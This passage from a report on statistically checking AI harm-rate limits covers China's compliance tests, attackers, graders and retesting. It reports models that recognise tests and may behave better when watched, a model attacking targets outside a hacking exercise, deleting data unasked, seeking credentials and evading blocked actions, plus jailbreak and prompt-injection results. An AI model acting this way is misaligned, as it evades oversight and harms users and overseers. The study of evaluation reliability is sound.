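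Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same family. If ρ is 0, the prompts are independent, and if ρ is 1, each family counts as a single test. Kaur gives an example with 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, which makes the design effect 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. With that design effect, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound after a clean run would rise from 0.57 percent to about 2 percent. A 1 percent limit would need about 1,017 prompts instead of 299.

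Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Both methods need a value for ρ, which an auditor can't estimate from a run with no failures because every result is the same. The auditor would have to estimate it from an earlier system that did fail, or assume a cautiously high value.

The effect can be large in real tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Anthropic's newest test of influence operations generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. Those 160 conversations give as much precision as about 84 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and about 29 if ρ is 0.5.

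Asking a model the same question repeatedly has a similar problem. Miller gives an example in which the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. A second answer to each question cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and six answers cut it by 56 percent. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

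A tester learns more about each prompt by collecting repeated answers. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from a small Llama model matched the majority verdict of 20 answers for 92.5 percent of prompts. But a majority verdict misses rare harms, since a prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in 20 would count as safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that models trained to follow instructions answer many queries harmfully if asked often enough, even when nobody tries to trick them. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply Clopper-Pearson intervals to a single prompt. Repeated answers to one prompt can count as independent trials, but the resulting bound holds only for that prompt.

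Harmful prompts and harmful responses are easily confused, as an early disclosure shows. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates that this puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24 and 1.22 percent. The rate per response matters for deployment because users receive responses, but nobody can calculate it exactly from the published figures.

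### Large samples and early stopping

People would need 10,000 hours to grade 300,000 answers at two minutes each. AI graders have made samples of this size practical, at least for large developers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used them to analyse about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, including about 700,000 for one model. Zero harms in 700,000 independent tests would give an upper bound on the harm rate of about one in 230,000. Kaur assumed that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 tests, which already looks too low.

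Williams and colleagues set a more modest target for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000. They also warn that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. A limit like aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour is even harder to verify by testing, because it would require three billion hours without a failure.

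AI graders also make mistakes, and these matter more as the limit gets lower. If a grader catches only 80 percent of harmful answers, a test run in which it finds none has to be 25 percent longer, or about 374,000 tests for a limit of one in 100,000. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will raise ten false alarms for every harmful answer that the limit permits. People then have to review the flagged answers, and their time becomes a large part of the cost.

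The standard bounds are valid only if the tester fixes the number of tests in advance, so they don't allow a tester to save money by stopping as soon as the evidence is good enough. Suppose a tester with a 1 percent limit plans 299 tests, sees one harmful answer, extends the run to 473, sees another and extends it to 628. A tester who chose any one of these totals in advance would pass a system exactly at the limit about 5 percent of the time, but a tester who tries all three in turn will pass it 9.3 percent of the time.

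Statisticians have developed bounds that stay valid no matter when the tester stops. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea as a gamble. In a simple version for a 1 percent limit, a gambler starts with $1 and bets on each test that the answer will be harmless. A harmless answer raises the gambler's money by 1 percent, and a harmful one takes away 99 percent of it. If the true harm rate is at or above the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore check after every answer and pass the system once the money reaches $20.

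With no harmful answers, this takes 302 tests, only three more than the fixed design. But after one harmful answer, the gambler would need more than 460 harmless ones to recover the loss. Staking half the money each time reduces that number to about 140, but doubles the number of tests needed when no answer is harmful, to about 600. Li and colleagues avoid choosing a single stake by averaging over many. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar methods to measure accuracy on benchmarks, where the tester also chooses which question to ask next.

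Li and colleagues use their method to bound the chance that the next session will reveal a type of failure testers haven't yet seen, which is slightly different from a harm rate. They tried it on records of coding agents, with a limit of 10 percent. When every session received a trusted label, testing stopped after 3,045 sessions on average. When a cheaper AI judge labelled most sessions and the method used trusted labels on a sample to correct for the judge's errors, testing needed only 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions. Leaving aside the cost of the AI judge, the second approach saves money if a trusted label costs more than about 2.7 times as much as running another session.

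## How is China's limit on harmful answers checked?

China checks its limit in two stages. The developer tests its model on questions it wrote itself, and the regulator then runs its own tests using unpublished criteria. An outsider with the developer's questions could repeat the first test, but passing it is weak evidence that the true harm rate is below the limit.

The limit comes from GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025 and translated into English by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output to contain none of 31 listed risks, so at most 10 percent can be harmful. Eight of the risks concern politics and public order, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are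 kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. "Harmful" therefore has a broader and more political meaning than in most Western tests, and even a truthful answer could count as harmful if it damages the "national image".

### The test as written

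The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every language and type of content the service offers. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each other risk. The developer randomly draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank and has people grade the model's answers. It also draws at least 1,000 questions and grades the answers with keyword filters or classifiers (models that sort content into categories). At least 90 percent of the answers must pass in each check. The standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), required three checks of 1,000 questions, one each by people, keyword filters and classifiers.

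A chatbot could avoid nearly all harmful answers by refusing every question, so the standard also tests refusals. The developer builds one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, religion and gender. People then ask the model at least 300 questions from each bank. It must refuse at least 95 percent of those from the first and at most 5 percent of those from the second. The developer must update all these banks at least once a month.

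Developers also may not train on a source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Automated tools check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

| Check | Minimum sample | Failures allowed | Failures allowed if the 95 percent upper confidence bound had to be below the limit |
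|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (people and automated tools, separately) | 1,000 | 100 | 84 |
| Failure to refuse | 300 | 15 | 8 |
| Unnecessary refusal | 300 | 15 | 8 |
| Bad training data (people) | 4,000 | 160 | 139 |

### How often a system above the limit passes

The standard compares the share of acceptable answers in the sample directly with 90 percent and does not require a confidence bound. A system passes with 100 harmful answers in a sample of 1,000, although its true harm rate could be as high as 11.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. To show at the same confidence level that its rate is below 10 percent, the system could give no more than 84 harmful answers.

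If the questions are independent, a system with a true harm rate of 11 percent passes a single check of 1,000 questions about 17 percent of the time. At 12 percent it passes less than 3 percent of the time, and at 15 percent almost never. The check therefore reliably catches systems far above the limit but is poor at catching those just above it. The check on training data is stricter because the sample is larger. A dataset with 5 percent bad items, one percentage point over its limit, passes the manual check less than one time in 500.

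Requiring both people and automated tools to find that at least 90 percent of answers are acceptable helps, but how much depends on how many questions the two samples share. The system that gives harmful answers 11 percent of the time would pass both checks about 3 percent of the time if they used entirely separate questions and both graded accurately, and 17 percent of the time if they used the same questions and agreed on every answer. Two random draws of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 share about 500 questions, so the real figure is between the two.

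Retesting raises these chances. With five attempts on fresh questions, the 11 percent system has a 60 percent chance of passing a single check at least once, without any change to the model. If the two checks use separate questions, the chance of passing both in the same attempt at least once is about 13 percent. The standard does not limit the number of attempts or require developers to report how many they made.

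Lowering the maximum from 100 harmful answers to 84 would nearly solve this problem. The 11 percent system would then pass a single check 0.4 percent of the time and would have a 2 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. But a compliant system with a 9 percent rate of harmful answers would pass only 27 percent of the time instead of 88 percent. Its developer would have to improve the model or pay for a larger test.

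These figures are also optimistic, because the questions in a bank are probably not independent. If they came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, as in Kaur's example, 1,000 questions would be equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the 11 percent system would pass a single check about 30 percent of the time.

### Who writes the questions and runs the test

The developer writes both the questions and the criteria for deciding whether an answer contains one of the 31 risks. The required minimums for each risk total 1,130 questions, so the developer of a 2,000-question bank can distribute the other 870 as it likes. If the model answers all 870 harmlessly, it can give harmful answers to 17 percent of the required questions and still have an overall harmful answer rate of 9.6 percent.

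No individual risk has its own limit. A model could promote terrorism in response to all 50 required questions on that subject, and those questions make up only 2.5 percent of the bank. The sample also contains too few questions on most risks to support separate conclusions about each one. If the bank has 20 questions on a risk, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and ten harmless answers can only rule out harm rates above about 26 percent.

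The Standardization Administration of China also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the test procedure does not require the final questions to be new to the model, so a developer could train and certify the model with the same questions. Monthly updates reduce this problem only if the new questions differ substantially from the old ones.

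Under the 2024 version, a developer could run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it ran its own, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal review had to sign the report. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, citing industry insiders, reported in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* that practically every developer ran its own tests. That was in 2024, when the national standard was still a draft, and practice may have changed since. The 2025 text mentions third-party evaluators as possible users of the standard but doesn't require developers to hire one.

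### What the regulator tests

The standard is a recommendation rather than a law, but companies have a strong reason to follow it. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The filing includes a safety assessment and the test questions.

The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the steps. The company gives the provincial internet office its documents and test accounts, some with the service's extra content filters and some without. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs safety tests. If the service fails, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and submits again. If it passes, the national office reviews the documents again and does its own technical assessment.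 A company that fails at the national stage has to start a new filing.

This gives the regulator much better access than most outside auditors of AI get. It has the developer's questions and can test the model with and without filters, so it could draw its own 1,000 questions and recalculate the harm rate, but it is unclear whether it does. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, says that the CAC's exact safety criteria are unknown and that companies do not publish their assessments or questions. Practice may also differ between provinces. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, describes interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Some believed that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others believed that the offices only forwarded documents to Beijing.

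According to a July 2024 Financial Times article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, officials asked each model large batches of questions, many of them about political sensitivities and Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company said a special team came to its office to do the audit. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its competitors for advice, and passed on the second attempt after a process that took months.

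The regulator may also expect more than the standard requires. Bit Wise cites advice from the technology company NetEase that developers should prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, because provincial offices often demand higher scores. A Wall Street Journal article from the same month, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, put the requirement at 20,000 to 70,000 questions. If a developer tested all 20,000 and the questions were independent, a system with an 11 percent harm rate would almost certainly fail. A larger question bank reduces sampling error, but it does not help if the questions are too easy or the model has trained on them.

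Some companies pay for help with the tests. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on agencies that work like exam tutors, training chatbots to meet the official requirements. Nobody can tell from a pass mark alone whether this training has made a model better at avoiding prohibited content in general or only better at handling the kinds of questions that examiners ask.

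### Failures and enforcement

The public record shows which services passed, but not how many failed. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice published on 20 November, reports 133 new filings in September and October and a total of 1,245 by the end of October. By then, another 955 applications had registered under a lighter procedure for services that use a model already on file. According to the Guangzhou guide, these applicants do not need to submit a safety assessment. The notice does not give harm rates or the number of rejections or attempts.

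One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may keep doing this for a long time. In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 percent of China's 305 models had completed a filing. The other 55 percent had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned to release them to the public.

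Nobody outside the process can calculate the chance of a false pass without knowing the number of attempts. Repeated testing is harmless if each failure leads to a real improvement, and companies do adjust their models between rounds. But some of the services that pass on a later attempt may just have been luckier with the questions.

The regulator does act against services after release. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content. The totals don't show whether any product had exceeded the 10 percent limit, because a regulator can remove a product for one prohibited answer or a missing filing without estimating a harm rate.

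### Why the bank's harm rate is not the users' harm rate

A pass under the written procedure means that the model gave acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of the sampled questions, by the developer's own criteria. It does not establish what share of the answers users receive are harmful, or even that the share is below 10 percent. The questions cover 31 risks in proportions that the developer chose, while most users ask about ordinary things such as homework and recipes. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 8 percent of the bank's questions, one user request in 1,000 resembles those questions, and the model answers everything else harmlessly. Then 0.008 percent of the answers users receive would be harmful, or 80,000 a day on a service that gives a billion answers a day.

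Filters can further lower the rate of harmful answers that users see. The standard's 90 percent limit applies to "model-generated content", meaning the model's original output before any further processing. A deployed service also scans what users type and what the model writes, and may block an answer or end the conversation.

Attacks raise the rate of harmful answers. Bit Wise notes that the draft standard tested models with simple questions and answers and did not require attempts to trick them. The final procedure doesn't require such attempts either, although developers must monitor for attacks after release. A model could refuse a direct question but answer it when the user claims to be doing academic research. Colville and colleagues found that several Chinese models were easier to trick into giving dangerous information in English than in Chinese, even though the standard requires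 question banks to cover every language a service supports.

The choice of questions also limits what a pass can show about severe harm. The 2024 version told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help create biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for these abilities, and the later draft dropped the passage. Colville and colleagues examined sample questions that the standards committee appears to have written. The only one about biological weapons was about how to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them. None tested whether a model would give information that could help someone commit suicide.

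## Does a measured rate describe real use?

A developer can draw a large random sample, do the statistics correctly and still report a harm rate far from the one in real use. Users may send different requests than testers do, attackers keep trying until something works, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Graders make mistakes, and the product usually changes soon after the test. An auditor can correct for much of this, but the best corrections need data from real use.

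### Requests that differ from the test

A test with no harmful answers bounds the harm rate only for the kind of requests it contained. Suppose all of a model's harmful answers concern drug interactions and the test includes no questions about drugs. A million harmless answers would then give no information about the risk to users who do ask about drugs. Kaur states formally that, without an assumption linking the test requests to real ones, such a test places no upper limit on the harm rate in use.

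Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set of prompts, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. A neural network that compares meanings gave almost the same figures. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so good results on both don't show that either resembles real use.

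Adversarial prompts are meant to differ from ordinary ones, though, and these may resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be compared with them to check.

The most direct remedy is to test on real requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that the company's staff had given to earlier models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra produce that turn, while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 tasks (0.063 percent), compared with 73 (0.135 percent) for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks are independent and the monitor is accurate, the 95 percent upper confidence bound for Astra is about 0.08 percent. But the tasks came from OpenAI's employees, and the company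 warns that the result does not directly measure safety for outside customers.

Another remedy is to make the mix of requests part of the claim. Under deVadoss's proposal, the company deploying a system files a declared mix of contexts, and the auditor draws test cases in those proportions. A cloud provider or app store then compares the declared mix with real traffic, and the company pays a penalty that grows with the difference.

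Without the penalty, a company would do best to declare mostly easy contexts. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments with eight contexts each and a 5 percent limit on the failure rate. In 421 of them, the real failure rate exceeded the limit. These deployments had a 46 percent chance of passing on average when companies could declare any mix of contexts without penalty. When the penalty's weight was ten times the value of the certificate, that chance fell to 0.2 percent, about the same as if every company had declared its mix truthfully. About one company in eight still misdeclared its mix, but too slightly to matter. The simulation included no real companies or AI systems, so it shows only that the incentives work in theory.

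The mix of questions people ask can determine whether a chatbot meets a limit on harmful answers. Suppose the limit is 100 harmful answers per 100,000, and a chatbot gives 20 per 100,000 on general questions and 1,000 per 100,000 on medical ones. The company declares that 5 percent of questions are medical, which gives an overall rate of 69 per 100,000. A year later the real share is 10 percent. If the rate for each type of question has stayed the same, the overall rate is now 118 per 100,000, which is above the limit.

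| Context | Harm rate | Harmful answers per 100,000, declared mix | Harmful answers per 100,000, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.02 percent | 19 | 18 |
| Medical questions | 1 percent | 50 | 100 |
| Total | | 69 | 118 |

The model has not changed, but the service now breaks the limit. It crosses the line when the medical share reaches about 8.2 percent.

Monitoring the mix of contexts takes far fewer conversations than monitoring harm. An auditor who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm needs about 150 random conversations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the medical share has doubled, but more than 20,000 to detect the resulting rise in the harm rate from 0.069 to 0.118 percent. However, monitoring the mix doesn't detect changes within a context. If users stop asking about colds and start asking about overdoses, the medical share stays the same while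 the harm rate for medical questions rises.

An average can also hide a small group of users for whom the system works badly. In another of deVadoss's examples, the system fails in 15 percent of cases for 1 percent of the traffic and in 2 percent of cases for the rest. With a 5 percent limit, this system passes an audit of 400 random cases 85 percent of the time. A useful test of the small group needs 312 cases from that group. An auditor who can identify the group's cases in advance can sample them directly, but one who samples all traffic at random needs about 31,200 cases in total.

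### Attackers who adapt

Random sampling works for ordinary users because they are not trying to make the model fail. Attackers choose their requests for that purpose and learn from each refusal. The harm rate they achieve depends on their skill, their tools and how long they try, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

Results for Astra show how much a measured rate depends on the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could hijack the model. Averaged over many scenarios, OpenAI estimates an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6 percent. Astra would then meet a 1 percent limit per attempt but far exceed a 1 percent limit per attacker if each attacker made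 15 attempts.

The result also depends on which model the attacks were designed to defeat. In one fixed set of attacks that sought high-risk biological information, Astra refused 97 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol only 6 percent. OpenAI had generated the set with automated attackers instructed to get past its earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, was bound to do badly. New attacks designed against Astra would probably succeed more than 3 percent of the time.

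Kaur's remedy is to calibrate the testers. They first run the same kind of campaign against a model known to be unsafe and another known to be safe, and record how often they find harm in each. Suppose they find it in 90 percent of campaigns against the unsafe model and 10 percent of those against the safe one. A campaign against the new model then has a 10 percent chance of finding nothing if that model is like the unsafe one, and a 90 percent chance if it is like the safe one. One campaign that finds nothing therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, and two multiply them by 81. If the question were whether the harm rate was 0.1 or 0.05 percent, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide as much evidence as one such campaign.

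Now suppose a second team finds harm in 85 percent of campaigns against the safe model, perhaps because it counts trivial failures. A campaign that finds no harm then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by only 1.5, and five such campaigns provide less evidence than one by the first team. Both teams find harm in 90 percent of campaigns against the unsafe model, so a company that reports only that rate leaves out the figure an auditor most needs, which is how often its testers find harm in the safe model. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration, and adds that developers often build suitable unsafe models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

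A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the last answer. A second trial requires someone, ideally a different person, to start again without knowledge of the first. Calibration therefore takes many separate campaigns. Ten successes in ten campaigns against the unsafe model would show only that its true success rate is above 74 percent. If the rate is 74 percent, and 10 percent against the safe model, a campaign with no success multiplies the odds that the new model resembles the safe one by about 3.5 instead of nine. The method also shows only which reference model the new one resembles, so it cannot confirm a limit such as one in 10,000.

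A regulator could instead set the limit as the effort an attacker needs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) already measures something close to this, how long its experts take to find a general way around a model's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, although the testers found weaknesses in every system. In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

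Effort limits need as much detail as harm rates. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a tester reports that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A limit of "five hours" would mean little unless it specified the kind of harm, as well as the testers' skill and tools, because automation can quickly make a figure in expert hours obsolete. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds general attacks on even the best-defended systems.

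One team's time is also only one observation. Suppose a rule requires that a skilled team have less than a 20 percent chance of success within 40 hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence, an auditor would need 14 independent teams to try and all fail. This test would be expensive but possible, and it would measure resistance to attack better than the model's refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts. To estimate a harm rate from the result, the auditor would still need to know how many people attack the system and how hard they try.

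### Models that recognise tests

Many models can distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real interactions. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones. But the models were asked directly, so the results don't measure how often they consider whether they are being tested when no one asks.

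The reasoning that models write before they answer gives some evidence of whether they notice they are being tested. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. When the evaluation company Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the rate was 41 percent at one reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. In a different set of tests, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but warned that they probably sometimes noticed without writing it down.

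It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous mentions of a test to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of models with downloadable weights. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the abilities to recognise a test and to act on that recognition vary independently. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to doubt a result, but it does not show how wrong the result is.

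A measured rate can also overstate harm in real use. In simulated hacking exercises run by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know whether it would have held back if it had thought the targets were real.

deVadoss offers a simple formula for the case where recognition makes a system behave better. If a system recognises a share d of the test cases, and recognition cuts its failure rate by a share ε, a true rate of p appears in the test as p(1 − dε). With d at 50 percent and ε at 60 percent, a true rate of 6 percent would appear as 4.2 percent. In an audit of 400 cases with a 5 percent limit, a system with a true rate of 6 percent passes 0.2 percent of the time if it never recognises the test, 9 percent if it recognises half the cases, and 74 percent if it recognises them all.

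If ε were 60 percent for Astra, its true failure rate would be about 6 percent higher than the measured rate, assuming the replay's recognition rate, and about 44 percent higher assuming Apollo's top rate. But nobody has measured ε for Astra, and the recognition rates miss any cases where it recognized a test without saying so.

An auditor can check whether a result holds after excluding cases where the model recognised a test. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53 percent for all tasks. This supports the claim that Astra improved on its predecessor, but both rates could still be too low if the models recognised tests without mentioning them. Some models may mention being tested so often that an evaluator can't reach a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language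 Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason.

deVadoss's stronger remedy is a sealed audit of real use. Before the traffic arrives, the auditor randomly selects which interactions to check and publishes the selection in encrypted form. The system cannot behave better in the selected cases because it has no way to identify them. Afterwards the auditor reveals the selection, which proves that nobody changed it, and independent judges grade the results. In the 6 percent example, the chance of a false pass stays at 0.2 percent however good the system is at recognising tests. But a sealed audit can start only after release, and it works only for harms that someone can recognise from the record.

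### Graders that make mistakes

If nobody reviews an automated grader's false alarms, the reported harm rate can be badly wrong. Suppose 0.1 percent of answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers. Among 100,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. The reported harm rate is about 1.1 percent, 11 times the true rate, and 92 percent of the flags are false alarms.

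*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that epidemiologists developed in the 1970s for imperfect medical tests. In terms of harm rates, it is:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.089 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.1 percent, which is correct. But to use the formula, the auditor has to estimate the grader's two error rates from answers that people have already labelled.

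For rare harms, the estimate of the false alarm rate has to be extremely precise. If the auditor estimates it at 1.05 percent when it is actually 1 percent, the corrected harm rate falls to 0.04 percent, less than half the true figure. An estimate of 1.1 percent makes the corrected rate negative. With 10,000 human-labelled safe answers, the standard error of the false alarm rate is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the harm rate. Reducing it to 0.01 points takes about a million such answers.

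*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction becomes less reliable as graders get worse. The corrected figure's variance grows with 1/J², where J is the grader's catch rate minus its false alarm rate, so halving J quadruples the variance. The corrected figure can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one.

It is usually better for people to review every flagged answer. In the example, they would read 1,089 answers instead of 100,000 and discard the 999 false alarms. The auditor would then need to correct only for harmful answers the grader missed, and could estimate its catch rate by testing it on answers already known to be harmful. If it caught 270 of 300, the true catch rate would probably be between 86 and 93 percent. The 90 confirmed cases would imply a harm rate of 0.097 to 0.105 percent, before allowing for sampling error. This works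 only if the known harmful answers resemble those in real use. A grader that catches crude threats may miss subtle medical errors, and a catch rate measured on threats would then make the estimated harm rate too low.

### Changes after the test

A test result applies to a particular configuration of model, instructions, tools and safeguards. A new model version can make some harms rarer and others more common. In OpenAI's replay, Astra had fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol but searched for login credentials more often.

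Changing only the instructions can affect the measured rate just as much. In simulated workplaces, OpenAI tested models with and without a policy that told them when to ask the user for approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, while Astra's barely changed, from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

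Giving a model a new tool can create harms that the old test could not have detected. A chatbot that can only write text cannot make an unauthorised payment, so a harm rate measured then does not include the risk of unauthorised payments after the company connects it to a bank account.

Even a change meant to improve safety makes earlier test results outdated. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but that AISI could not verify the final version. The new safeguards may well have been better, but the six-hour figure no longer applied to the product.

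The test can also change. Less than three weeks after publishing Astra's results, OpenAI reran some of its alignment tests with slight updates. In one, the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action rose from 5 to 7.3 percent. OpenAI warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. To find out whether a product has become safer, an auditor therefore has to run the old and new configurations on the same test.

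deVadoss proposes a strict rule for retesting. The certificate contains a digital fingerprint of the configuration and lapses if the fingerprint changes, if monitoring raises an alarm, or after a set number of uses. Until the system passes again, a fallback such as human staff takes over. The EU AI Act, by comparison, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", and deVadoss would count any change to the configuration as one.

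That would be expensive for a product that changes every week, since showing that a harm rate is below one in 1,000 takes at least 2,995 tests each time. A cheaper rule could require a full retest only for a new model or tool. For other changes, it could require a smaller test of the contexts they could affect. But the AISI result shows that a change of wording can matter a great deal, so the company should not decide alone which changes are small.

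Frequent retesting also makes a false pass more likely. Halving the permitted error at each test limits that risk, but it can also cause many good versions to fail. deVadoss simulated 24 successive versions of a system, of which 70 percent were safely below the limit and the rest exactly at it. Halving kept the chance of any false pass to 1 percent, but only 21 percent of the good versions passed. With a constant 5 percent error level, 94 percent of them passed, and the chance of at least one false pass was 23 percent.

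A third method gives the company an error allowance that grows after each pass and shrinks after each failure. It passed 92 percent of the good versions and kept false passes to about 3 percent of all certificates, although the chance of at least one false pass was 34 percent. A regulator that can quickly withdraw a bad version might accept that risk. If the harm cannot be undone, even one false pass may be too many, and the company would have to release fewer versions or test each one far more.

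## Can very rare outputs be estimated without seeing them?

Researchers have several ways to estimate how often a model gives an output too rare to appear in a test of practical size. Each relies on an assumption about how the outputs testers can observe relate to the ones they can't. Some estimates are good enough to show that a system probably exceeds a limit, but none can yet be used to certify that a large model stays below a limit such as one in a billion.

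### Certification with RoMA and gRoMA

Levy and Perl argue that regulators could already issue such certificates. An authority would first set a maximum failure probability, δ, and an input domain, ε, which covers the variations a system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera lens or different wordings of a request. Two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, would then produce what Levy and Perl call a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the failure rate. The system would pass if this bound were no higher than δ.

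Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe the first tool, which tests a classifier around one input at a time:

1. The tester makes hundreds or thousands of slightly altered copies of an image.
2. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong label.
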